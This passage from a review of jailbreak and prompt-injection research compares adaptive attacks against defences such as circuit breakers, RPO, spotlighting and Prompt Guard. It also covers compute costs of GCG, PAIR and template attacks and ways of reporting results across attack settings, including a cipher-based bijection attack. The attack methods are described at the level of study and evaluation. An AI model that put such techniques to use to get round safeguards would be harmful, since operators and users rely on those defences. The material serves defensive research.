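When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack with a new random seed, the totals were again 72 and 48 successes. About a quarter of the requests changed outcome, but the changes cancelled out. A list of the requests that a defence stopped in one run is therefore much less reliable than the overall rate.

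### Attackers who tune the attack to the defence

Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker used the same method against every defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose and tuned the attack for each defence and gave it ample computation. They tested 12 defences that used added prompts, training, filters or secret information, and their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported rates near zero.

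Two of these defences, circuit breakers and the optimised protective suffix RPO, also appear in the comparisons on open chat models. On HarmBench requests, Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against circuit breakers. Circuit breakers had held up well in earlier tests, with an average attack success rate of about 12% over the 13 attacks in *SoK*. Those attacks were mostly general methods, and the newer result suggests that the earlier tests greatly overstated how well circuit breakers would withstand a determined attacker.

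Many of the other results concern prompt injection. Spotlighting let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Attacks on Prompt Guard also succeeded more than 90% of the time, while those on PIGuard, a similar filter, succeeded 71% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the attacker has a different goal. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by their results, since they used different tests for different defences.

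People were still better attackers than programs. Over 500 people took part in an online competition to defeat the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in 100%, compared with 69% for an automated search. A scenario counted as a success if any participant succeeded at least once, so the 100% doesn't describe what a typical participant could do.

### Whether the attacker's costs should count

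Nasr and colleagues test whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They draw on computer security, where testers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. A fixed set of prompts covers only existing attacks, and a defence can be trained to recognise those without getting better at stopping new ones. A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if the attacker barely tried. They accept a defence that relies on computational difficulty only if breaking it is beyond current technology, which rules out one that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours.

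Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that real attackers have limited resources and will give up if an attack takes more effort than it is worth. If attackers are allowed ten attempts, a model that complies at once and one that complies on the tenth attempt both have a 100% attack success rate, although the second takes far more effort to break. A defence that can't stop every attack could therefore still be useful if it makes attacks take more effort.

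Effort is measured by the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, and the total includes operations by the target, the judge and any attacker model. The table shows the average number of operations per request needed to reach a 50% success rate on Qwen2.5-7B, for 200 HarmBench requests with Llama-3.1-8B as judge.

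| Attack | Trillion operations to reach 50% | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 400 | 73% |
| PAIR | 39 | 97% |
| Wei and colleagues' templates | 23 | 94% |

GCG takes about ten times as much computation as PAIR because each step tests 128 altered prompts. It ran for only ten steps here, far short of the 500 its designers used, so the 73% is not its best result. On the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, GCG needed 20 trillion operations and the templates needed 8 trillion. On the 7-billion-parameter model, GCG needed 20 times as many operations as it did on the smallest, while the templates needed less than three times as many. An attacker who wants to limit computation would use the templates.

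Extra safety training had mixed effects on the compute attacks needed. PAIR needed 31 trillion operations to reach 50% on the original Qwen3-4B and 45 trillion on a version with extra safety training. But GCG reached 50% on the safer version with 189 trillion operations, after failing to do so on the original within ten steps.

All these attacks take little time. On one graphics processor, Ehghaghi and colleagues took between half an hour and an hour to run PAIR or the templates on 200 requests, and between three and ten hours to run GCG. That is under 20 seconds per request for PAIR or the templates and about one to three minutes for GCG. A tenfold increase from seconds to minutes would deter few people, so the extra time does not protect these particular models, although a defence that slowed attacks much more could deter attackers.

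Limits on access are a better reason to care about the attempt budget. He and colleagues point out that commercial services restrict how often a customer can send prompts, and may warn or suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. Under these limits, an attack that needs five answers is more dangerous than one that needs 500, even if both eventually succeed. This protection disappears when the attacker has downloaded the model, and it is weaker when the attacker can search for a working prompt on an open copy and send only that prompt to the service.

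Some newer measures account for the attacker's effort or spending. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a successful attack less credit the more extra queries it took. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak that works reliably. Both suit an operator worried about casual misuse, because they treat attacks that take more queries or money as less threatening. Nasr and colleagues' test measures the worst case instead, so a defence could do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

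### Reporting success across attack settings

Most attacks have settings that the tester must choose, such as PAIR's style of argument or its number of rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, proposed in May 2026 that papers report results for every setting they try, along with two summary measures. The first compares the best setting with the average:

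variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

The first measure is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. The second, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

One test ran PAIR with three styles of argument and one, two or three rounds. The other ran bijection learning, a cipher attack that teaches the model a code through examples and then sends the request in that code, with 36 settings. Both tests used the same 100 HarmBench requests and HarmBench's classifier.

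| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Reporting only PAIR's best setting would leave out 19 requests on which another setting worked. Maple and colleagues would keep the best rate, which shows how well a single well-chosen setting can do, but report the other figures beside it. They argue that this takes little extra work because the tester has usually run several settings anyway.

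But the mean depends on which settings the tester includes. The best bijection setting on Mistral-7B leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the 81% comes from a request that isn't encoded. Settings that change most or all of the letters rarely worked, perhaps because the model couldn't read the code, and they pull the mean down to 15.9%. A tester who left them out would report a much lower variant sensitivity for the same attack.

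Union coverage also rises with the number of tries. Using all 36 settings gives each request 36 chances, while using only the best setting gives it one. Maple and colleagues take the gap in coverage as evidence that different settings work on different requests, but some of it could come from the extra tries. Running the best setting 36 times, with the model's answers sampled at random, would show how much.
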